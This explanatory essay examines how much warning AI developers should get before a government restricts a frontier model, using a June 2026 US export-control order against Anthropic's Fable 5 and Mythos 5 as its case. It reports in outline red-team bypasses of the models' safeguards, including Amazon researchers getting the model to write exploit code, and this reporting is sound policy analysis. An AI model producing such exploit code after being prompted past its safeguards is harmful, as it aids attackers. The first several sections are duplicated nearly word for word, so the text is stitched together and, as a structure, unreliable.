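# How much warning AI developers should get before a government restricts a frontier model

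## What a deployment restriction is and what counts as notice

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models, and people use them to write software, analyse documents, do research and look for security flaws. A deployment restriction is a government action that blocks or delays the use of such a model, or limits who may use it. It can be a binding order, which the company is legally required to follow, or a request, which the company can at least in principle refuse. It can come before release, when hardly anyone outside the company has the model, or afterwards, when many people may already rely on it.

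The US government used both binding orders and requests in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department issued a binding order, effective immediately, requiring Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had launched three days earlier. Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI announced that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), when the limits ended in July, a White House official disputed that the government had cleared the model, saying OpenAI had never needed permission.

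Most of the evidence on short-notice restrictions comes from the United States, because the sudden actions have happened there. The pattern continued into the autumn, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), it wanted to be sure US systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners abroad.

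### How a frontier model reaches its users

What a government can achieve by restricting a model, and how fast, depends on where the model is located. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the computers that run it. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Everyone else has to send requests to someone who can.

Most people use a frontier model through the developer's own app or website, usually on a subscription. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. Some buy the same access through a cloud company that resells it. Fable 5 was available through all three routes. Anthropic offered it in its subscription plans and over its API. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sold it through Amazon Bedrock, which keeps customers' data inside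 Amazon's infrastructure, and through a separate platform that Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* also mentions access through Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

In all three cases the weights stay on machines that the developer or a few contracted cloud companies control. Every use of the model is a request to those machines, so if they stop responding, everyone loses access at once. Resale complicates this slightly, since a shutdown on Amazon's service presumably needs Amazon to act as well as Anthropic, but only a few companies would have to act.

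The fourth route is to publish the weights so that anyone can download them, as Meta has done with its Llama models and the Chinese developer DeepSeek with R1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, notes that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all users, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install an update or give back a copy. Sites that host the downloads, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take a model down. This deters casual misusers, but determined ones can find copies stored or posted elsewhere. A restriction on an open-weight model is therefore most effective before release.

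Shutting off a closed model does not recover the outputs it has already produced, which are valuable in themselves. For example, a developer can use them for distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that it had previously identified large-scale attempts to do this to its models. Turning a model off for everyone is technically simple, but turning it off for only some users requires knowing who they are. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so an order about foreign nationals ended access for Americans too.

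### Five things that "notice" can mean

People who argue about whether a restriction came with notice may be using "notice" in different senses, at least five of which are worth distinguishing.

- Published criteria: the government announces, before any case arises, what kind of finding would lead it to restrict a model.
- Private notice: officials tell the affected company before the public knows.
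- Lead time: the time between the moment a company learns of a restriction and the moment it takes effect.
- A compliance period: time after the restriction takes effect during which the government still allows some conduct, or does not yet penalise it.
- A statement of reasons, with a chance to fix or be heard: officials explain what they have found, and the company can cure the problem or contest the finding.

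A government can grant any one of these without the others. The June order came with private notice but almost no lead time. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), relaying an Axios story based on an unnamed source, put the warning at 90 minutes. With an ordinary published regulation, a company gets weeks or months of lead time but may learn of the rule at the same moment as its rivals.

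Lead time and a compliance period both give a company time, but they expose the government to different risks. During lead time, an attacker can still use the model as before. During a compliance period, an agency can restrict some uses sooner than others. For example, it could bar new customers and all security-related use immediately, but give existing business customers, such as banks and hospitals, 30 days to move their work to another model. That would stop most of the dangerous use at once.

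Few published criteria existed in 2026. President Trump's executive order of June 2 directed agencies to build a framework for vetting models before release, but by OpenAI's account in Fortune (2026), that framework did not yet exist when the company staggered GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government approved the first customers, but it was unclear what made a customer eligible, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Participating companies may know what it contains, but an unpublished framework cannot help customers, investors or new developers predict what the government will do.

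Whether the government gives the developer its reasons is a separate question. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) sets this account beside that of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. The two accounts conflict over how serious the flaw was, but they could both be true about notice, because officials can demand a fix without putting the finding in writing. A company in that position has had some chance to fix the flaw, but it has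 little to check the finding against and no written finding to show a court.

In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated August 3, five senators asked the administration for its public standards, its criteria for imposing or lifting a restriction, and a process that includes notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines for decisions, standards for emergencies and a route of appeal.

### Rules, orders and requests

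In US law, how much notice an agency must give, and to whom, depends first on whether it is issuing a rule or an order. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how agencies make rules and orders and how courts review them, places most agency decisions in one of these two categories. A rule sets out law or policy for the future, while an order is the final disposition of any other matter. The definitions in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* expressly include licensing under orders, and licensing covers suspending, limiting or attaching conditions to a permission as well as granting one. As a working distinction, rules apply generally and orders apply to particular cases. A legal handbook's chapter, also titled *Administrative Procedure Act*, likens rulemaking to legislation and describes adjudication, the process that ends in an order, as settling the parties'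 past and present rights and liabilities. It notes that the line is not always clear.

Part of the trouble is that the statute defines a rule as a statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect". Read literally, this could include an instruction to a single company about its future conduct. The American Bar Association proposed deleting "or particular", and the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, agreed in *Statement #3* (1973), but Congress left the words in. The Conference also observed that a measure can be general even if it directly covers only one or a few parties, so long as others may later join the class. Because so few companies develop frontier models, a measure covering every model above a stated level of hacking ability might bind only one developer at first and still be a rule.

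To make a rule, an agency must ordinarily publish a proposal, take public comments, and publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. There are exceptions, of which "good cause" is the best known. An agency issuing an order has none of these duties to the public. Its duties to the company depend on the statute it is acting under, the APA's provisions for adjudication and licences, and the constitutional guarantee of due process. The requirements differ because a rule may affect too many people for the agency to hear each of them, whereas an order names a party it can hear directly.

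Export control, which lawyers take to be the basis of the June order, is largely exempt from both sets of duties, because Congress excluded it from most of the APA's procedures in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can send a company an "is informed" letter saying it now needs a licence for a stated export. Rozenshtein describes the letter as imposing that requirement immediately, with no public comment. The government does not publish these letters, though they often come before broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A rival developer whose model has the same weakness may get no warning from the letter, and customers, who are not parties to it, get none. Anthropic said it had deployed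 the withdrawn model to hundreds of millions of people. Those users depended on the company or the news for any warning.

A request fits neither definition. It doesn't set law or make a final decision, so the APA doesn't require notice for it. In practice a request can differ little from an order, since a company that gets one from a White House office knows which agencies could follow it up. The senators evidently had this in mind when they asked what legal authority the government relies on when it seeks changes to a model, even informally, and raises the prospect of an export control if the company doesn't make them. If officials can get the effect of an order by asking, they also avoid any procedure an order would have required.

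### The case for warning and the case against it

The first argument for notice is predictability. The senators argue that if developers, customers and allied governments cannot tell when the US might withdraw a model, developers will delay releases, businesses will keep American models out of critical work, and some will turn to Chinese ones. This is more a forecast than a finding. The senators' one market signal is that a blacklisted Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, which is suggestive at best, since share prices move for many reasons. The argument that notice allows orderly compliance has firmer support, because the June order hit users it was not aimed at, and a company with more time might have found a way to separate them from its targets. Notice should also reduce mistakes, because the developer knows the model best. Anthropic told the government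 that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any jailbreak, a claim that outside testers could have checked quickly. Had officials tested it first, they would have had either a stronger case for the order or a reason not to issue it.

On the other hand, warning delays the protection a restriction is meant to provide. If a jailbreak really does help people build cyber weapons, as Sacks maintained, every hour of warning gives them another hour to use it. Warnings also leak, because a company preparing to withdraw a model has to tell its engineers, its cloud partners and probably its largest customers. Attackers who learn that a government is worried about a particular model then know where to look. Lead time also gives people a chance to evade the restriction. Customers could stockpile outputs, a competitor could copy the model's answers in bulk for distillation, or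 a developer could rush out a release before the deadline. It is hard to judge from the June order how much evasion would happen, because the order left almost no time for anyone to try. But the means exist, and the incentive is strongest for the models a government would most want to restrict.

I think people often mix these arguments together, which makes the conflict look worse than it is, because the risks are much greater for some kinds of notice than for others.

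## What a deployment restriction is and what counts as notice

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and people use them to write software, analyse documents, do research and look for security flaws. A deployment restriction is a government action that stops or delays the use of such a model, or limits who may use it. It can be a binding order, which the company must follow by law, or a request, which the company can refuse, at least in principle. It can come before release, when hardly anyone outside the company has the model, or afterwards, when many people may already rely on it.

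The US government used both binding orders and requests in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, with immediate effect, from two models it had launched three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI announced that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request". When the limits ended in July, a White House official disputed that the government had cleared the model, saying OpenAI had never needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

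Most of the evidence on short-notice restrictions comes from the United States, because the sudden actions have happened there. They continued into the autumn, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to be sure that US systems were secure before partners abroad got the models.

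### How a frontier model reaches its users

What a government can achieve by restricting a model, and how fast, depends on where the model is stored and run. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the computers that run it. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and everyone else has to send requests to someone who can.

Most people use a frontier model through the developer's own app or website, usually on a subscription. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. Some buy API access through a cloud company that resells it. Anthropic offered Fable 5 in its subscription plans and over its API. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, sold it both through Amazon Bedrock, which keeps customers' data inside Amazon's infrastructure,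 and through a separate platform that Anthropic operates. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* also mentions access through Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

In all three cases the weights stay on machines that the developer or a few cloud companies control. Every use of the model requires a new request to those machines, so if they stop responding, everyone loses access at once. A shutdown on Amazon's service presumably requires Amazon to act as well as Anthropic, but even with resale, only a few companies need to act.

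The fourth route is to publish the weights so that anyone can download them, as Meta has done with its Llama models and the Chinese developer DeepSeek with R1. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors, the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all users, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install an update or give back a copy. Sites that host the downloads, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take a model down. That deters casual misusers, but anyone determined can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A restriction on an open-weight model is therefore most effective if imposed before release.

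Shutting off a closed model does not retrieve its past outputs, which are valuable in themselves. Developers can use them for distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that it had previously identified large-scale attempts to do this to its models. Turning a model off for everyone is technically simple, but turning it off for only some users requires knowing who they are. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so an order about foreign nationals ended access for Americans too.

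### Five things that "notice" can mean

People who disagree about whether a restriction came with notice may mean quite different things by "notice". At least five meanings are worth distinguishing.

- Published criteria: the government announces, before any case arises, what kind of finding would lead it to restrict a model.
- Private notice: officials tell the affected company before the public knows.
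- Lead time: the time between the moment a company learns of a restriction and the moment it takes effect.
- A compliance period: time after the restriction takes effect during which the government still allows some conduct, or does not yet penalise it.
- A statement of reasons, with a chance to fix or be heard: officials explain what they have found, and the company can cure the problem or contest the finding.

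A government can grant any one of these and deny the others. The June order came with private notice and almost no lead time. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) put the warning at an hour and a half, citing an Axios story that relied on an unnamed source. An ordinary published regulation, by contrast, gives a company weeks or months of lead time, but the company may learn of the rule at the same time as its rivals.

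Lead time and a compliance period both give a company time, but they expose the government to different risks. During lead time, would-be attackers can use the model as freely as before. A compliance period can restrict some uses sooner than others. For example, an agency could immediately bar new customers and all security-related use, which would stop most of the dangerous use, while giving existing business customers such as banks and hospitals 30 days to finish moving their work to another model.

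Few criteria have been published in 2026. President Trump's executive order of June 2 directed agencies to build a framework for vetting models before release, but according to OpenAI in Fortune (2026), that framework did not yet exist when the company staggered GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government approved the first customers, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) found it unclear what made a customer eligible. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Participating companies may know its contents, but customers, investors and new developers cannot use an unpublished framework to predict government decisions.

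Whether the government explains its reasons is a separate question. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) also reports the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. The two accounts conflict over how serious the flaw was, but they could both be true about notice, because officials can demand a fix without putting the finding in writing. A company in that position has had some chance to fix the flaw, but it has little to check the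 finding against and little evidence to show a court.

In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated August 3, five senators asked the administration for several of these things separately: its public standards, its criteria for imposing or lifting a restriction, and a process that includes notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines for decisions, standards for emergencies and a route of appeal.

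### Rules, orders and requests

In US law, how much notice an agency must give, and to whom, depends first on whether it is making a rule or issuing an order. Most agency decisions fall into one of these two categories under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute on how agencies make rules and orders and how courts review them. A rule sets out law or policy for the future. Under the definitions in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, an order is the final disposition of any other matter, expressly including licensing, which covers suspending, limiting or attaching conditions to a permission as well as granting one. A legal handbook's chapter, *Administrative Procedure Act*, compares rulemaking to legislation and describes adjudication, the process that ends in an order, as settling the parties' past and present rights and liabilities. Rules usually apply generally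 and orders to particular parties, but the line is not always clear.

Part of the trouble is that the statute defines a rule as a statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect". Read literally, an instruction to a single company about its future conduct could be a rule. The American Bar Association proposed deleting "or particular", and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, agreed in its *Statement #3* (1973). Congress left the words in. The Conference also observed that a measure can be general even if it directly covers only one or a few parties, so long as others may later join the class. This matters for AI because the industry has so few leading companies. A measure covering every model above a stated level of hacking ability might bind only one developer at first and still be a rule.

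Before making a rule, an agency must ordinarily publish a proposal, take public comments, and publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. There are exceptions, the best known being "good cause". An agency issuing an order owes the public none of these duties. Its duties to the company depend on the statute it is acting under, the APA's provisions for adjudication and licences, and the constitutional guarantee of due process. The procedures differ because a rule may affect too many people for the agency to hear each of them, so it hears the public at large, whereas an order names a party it can hear directly.

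Export control, the most likely legal basis of the June order, is largely exempt from both sets of duties, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 removed it from most of the APA's procedures. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for a stated export. Rozenshtein explains that the requirement binds immediately, with no public comment. The government does not publish these letters, though they often come before broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A rival developer whose model has the same weakness may never see the letter, and customers do not see it either, because they are not parties to it. Anthropic said it had deployed the withdrawn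 model to hundreds of millions of people, and those users depended on the company or the news for any warning.

A request fits neither definition because it doesn't prescribe law or make a final decision, so the APA doesn't require notice. In practice, a request can differ little from an order, since a company that hears from a White House office knows which agencies could follow up. The senators evidently had this in mind when they asked what legal authority the government relies on when it seeks changes to a model, even informally, and suggests it may impose an export control if the company doesn't make them. If officials can get the effect of an order by asking, they also avoid any procedure an order would have required.

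### The case for warning and the case against it

The case for notice starts with predictability. The senators argue that if developers, customers and allied governments cannot tell when the US might withdraw a model, developers will delay releases, businesses will keep American models out of critical work, and some will turn to Chinese ones. This is mostly a forecast. The senators' one market signal is that the share price of a Chinese lab on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June suspension, which is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. The argument that notice allows orderly compliance has firmer support. The June order cut off users whom the government had not targeted, and a company with more time might have found a way to separate them. Notice should also reduce mistakes, because the developer knows the model best. Anthropic told the government that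 other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any jailbreak, a claim that outside testers could check quickly. Testing it first would have given officials either a stronger case for the order or a reason not to issue it.

But warning also delays the protection a restriction is meant to provide. If a jailbreak helps people build cyber weapons, as Sacks maintained, every hour of lead time is another hour in which they can use it. News of the restriction can also leak, because a company preparing to withdraw a model has to tell its engineers, its cloud partners and probably its largest customers. Attackers who learn that a government is worried about a particular model then know where to look. Warning also gives people time to evade the restriction. Customers could stockpile outputs, a competitor could copy the model's answers in bulk for distillation, or a developer could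 rush out a release before the deadline. The June order is little guide to how much of this would happen, because it left almost no time for anyone to try. But the means exist, and the incentive is strongest for the models a government would most want to restrict.

Some kinds of notice carry these dangers much more than others. Publishing criteria discloses nothing about a pending case, though a developer might tune a model to fall just under a threshold. A written statement of reasons could expose the flaw if it circulated widely, but this is much less likely if it goes only to the company that has to repair it. The conflict is sharpest over lead time. An extra day of warning is worth giving if the disruption and error it prevents outweigh the harm expected that day, including whatever evaders gain. The developer of a closed model can reduce that harm in the meantime by tightening safeguards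 and monitoring traffic. But if a model's weights are about to be made public, one day may be enough to make the restriction pointless.

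## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order against Anthropic shows that a company can get very little time to withdraw a model, and that it can be hard to determine afterwards how much time it had. Anthropic's statements and the Commerce Department's letters establish the main points. Most of the detail about the hours in between comes from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, so it matters which side each claim came from.

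### Before the launch

The trouble began in April, when Anthropic gave the first version of Mythos to a small group of companies instead of releasing it to the public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The companies used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the group grew from 12 launch partners to include some 40 more US software companies. Some weeks before the June order, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

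The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls about two weeks before the order, during a dispute over a telecoms firm's access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut off the firm without any such threat. The Washington Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Post's sources were anonymous, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cautioned that the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also executive chairman of Amazon, whose complaint set off the order. If the report is right, officials had been considering controls for at least days and had time to plan what they would tell the company. Anthropic may have suspected that export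 controls were possible, but the earlier dispute was about access to Mythos, so it gave the company little reason to expect the same response to a flaw in Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic seems to have had encouraging signals about Fable 5. It said that the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned release date and that officials did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had approved the deployment. That is a stronger claim, since officials can fail to object without approving anything. But according to Axios' *Trump admin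 blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official may have meant the days before the launch or the calls on the day of the order.

### From launch to Amazon's report

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

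Evidence that the safeguards could be bypassed was public from the first day. Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses), posted on June 9 that his team had got past them within hours. He also reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities at once. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) describes it as unclear whether this work had any part in the order. Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find some kind of jailbreak. Anyone following the release therefore already knew that the safeguards could be bypassed, and the dispute three days later was over how serious one particular bypass was.

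Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a reseller of its models, found that bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes in outline how Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those from other labs.

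A person familiar with Amazon's discussions gave Politico another account of how the report reached the government, saying the administration had asked the company for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Amazon declined to discuss it. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. So at least six other companies had discussed Anthropic's model with officials by the time the government contacted Anthropic.

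### June 12, hour by hour

The sequence on Friday, in US Eastern time, was roughly as follows.

- Morning: senior officials meet to discuss the model, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Bessent joins remotely. (Politico, from officials)
- About noon: the government first asks to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. (Politico, from a person close to Anthropic)
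- 1 p.m.: the government tells Anthropic that it has 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". (Axios, from an Anthropic source)
- By about 1:15 p.m.: Amodei is on the phone with senior officials, in the first of three calls. (Politico, which has the time from a person close to Anthropic and the number of calls from officials)
- 5:21 p.m.: the Commerce Department's letter arrives. (Anthropic)
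- About 10 p.m.: users lose access to Fable 5. (Axios)

The 90 minutes that became shorthand for the episode were therefore a deadline set by phone, before any written order. That deadline would have passed at about 2:30 p.m. The letter came nearly three hours later, and the models stayed up for more than four and a half hours after the letter. Anthropic had about ten hours between its first reported contact with the government that day and the shutdown, but the order was binding as soon as the letter came.

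About six senior officials took part in the calls, including Bessent, Cairncross and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Politico, Amodei assumed there had been a misunderstanding. He argued that the bypass was specific and posed less risk than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. The officials urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government on the flaw. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it. A senior White House official said Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision".

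Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central sentence of Lutnick's letter to Amodei, which begins "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license". Anthropic had to apply before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. The document was an "is informed" letter, and its legal basis is contested.

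### Two accounts of the warning

A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. Officials also said they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". They complained that Anthropic did not take the problem seriously. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was "no, we're not going to do anything". This broadly matches Sacks's public statement that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

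People close to Anthropic reject most of this. After Politico published its story, one of them said there was never any "begging — or asking", "just a declared 90 minute deadline" and no details of the threat. Another told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had not previously indicated that it saw the export of Fable as a national security threat.

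Officials told Axios that they had spoken to Anthropic for hours "early Friday". Other officials told Politico that they first tried to reach Amodei after a morning meeting, which is hard to reconcile with that account. But if he was on the phone by 1:15 p.m. and the letter came at 5:21 p.m., there was time for hours of discussion that afternoon. The two sides also dispute why he was unavailable at noon, though by the company's account his absence caused a delay of at most an hour and a quarter.

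Officials could easily have seen their demand to withdraw the model within 90 minutes as a request, while the company saw it as an ultimatum. Amodei may not have refused outright. According to Politico, he argued, asked for more information and made no commitment, which officials in a hurry might well have taken as a refusal.

Anthropic's claim about the evidence has better support, because others have seen the letter. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's own statement that evening was somewhat milder than the "no details" its defenders described. The company acknowledged the verbal evidence and said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. So by the end of the day Anthropic probably knew what the officials were worried about, but it lacked a written finding from the government, including whatever the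 NSA had concluded.

Anthropic later ran tests to support its claim about other models. In those tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. Her opinion is worth more than most because she had seen the report, though Anthropic chose whom to show it to. The officials' reference to the NSA establishes that the agency looked at the findings, but not whether it compared Fable 5 with models already on the market, which was the main point in dispute.

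### Why everyone lost access

The letter applied to foreign persons, and most Americans could keep using the models. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Commerce treated access to a model the same way, so blocking users outside the country would not have been enough. The restriction also covered a foreign engineer visiting California, for example, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

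Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the export rules, a "foreign person" is someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, so Anthropic would also have needed to know the immigration status of its foreign users in the United States. It was already blocking access from countries such as China, but a user's location does not establish their nationality or immigration status.

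Officials may well have expected the total shutdown. They had spent the afternoon asking Anthropic to take the models down for everyone, and an administration official told Axios that the model needed to stay "locked down" until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks. The official seemed to be describing a withdrawal. If that was the aim, the lack of time to separate foreign users from Americans mattered less to the government than to customers.

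### Eighteen days to withdrawal

Talks started immediately. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that its technical staff met officials almost every day and that some staff were in Washington by Sunday. The first in-person meetings took place on Monday, June 15, according to Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026), and a senior White House official expected a resolution to take more than a few days. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks reached an impasse on Tuesday.

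Nobody had said publicly what would end the restriction. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that no one could bypass, which many AI security experts think is impossible. The official who wanted the model locked down had named a different condition, hardening the government's own systems, which Anthropic could do little about. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that an attitude fix might be enough, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". On June 18 four members of Congress (2026) from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the requirement, who would decide and by when. They also asked when the government had first raised its concerns with Anthropic, and whether it had given the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

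The government first eased the order on June 26, two weeks after issuing it and three days after a customer sued to overturn it. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick listed them in an annex and exempted their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own, from the licence requirement, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government approved employers and let them give access to their staff, so nobody had to check employees' nationalities. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained restricted.

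Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model produces, to block the bypass. Anthropic reported that it stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. According to the company, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is striking, because the government had found the old safeguards alarming enough to justify an emergency order. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap that matters. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

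Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. His letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), cited a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would end up with the wrong users. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) gives the fullest account of the letter. It recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reconsider and to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter sets no criteria for deciding whether either has happened, and has no provision for notice, a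 hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic's own list of promises was longer. It offered the government earlier access to models and their safeguards before release, staff to work alongside government testers, quick reports of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It is unclear how much of this Commerce required. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was uncertain which technical or policy changes had addressed the department's concerns, particularly about foreign nationals. The nationality issue seems to have ended with the licence requirement, since Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide.

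Access returned on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the market as back where it had been before the order, with Anthropic now promising closer cooperation. A Commerce spokesman presented the two weeks up to the partial release as evidence of how fast the government could work. Fable 5 users had gone 18 days without the model, after having access for three days before the order.

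### What notice Anthropic got

Published criteria were the most clearly absent of the five kinds of notice. The June 2 executive order had disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models, as Spencer Fane points out. Anthropic had taken part in voluntary testing, and by its account officials had not objected to the launch. It had no published standard from which to infer that a partial jailbreak would lead to a recall. An administration official offered something like a criterion only afterwards, telling Axios that other models did not pass the bar set by Mythos and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. The official did not explain how a rival developer could tell whether its model had reached that level.

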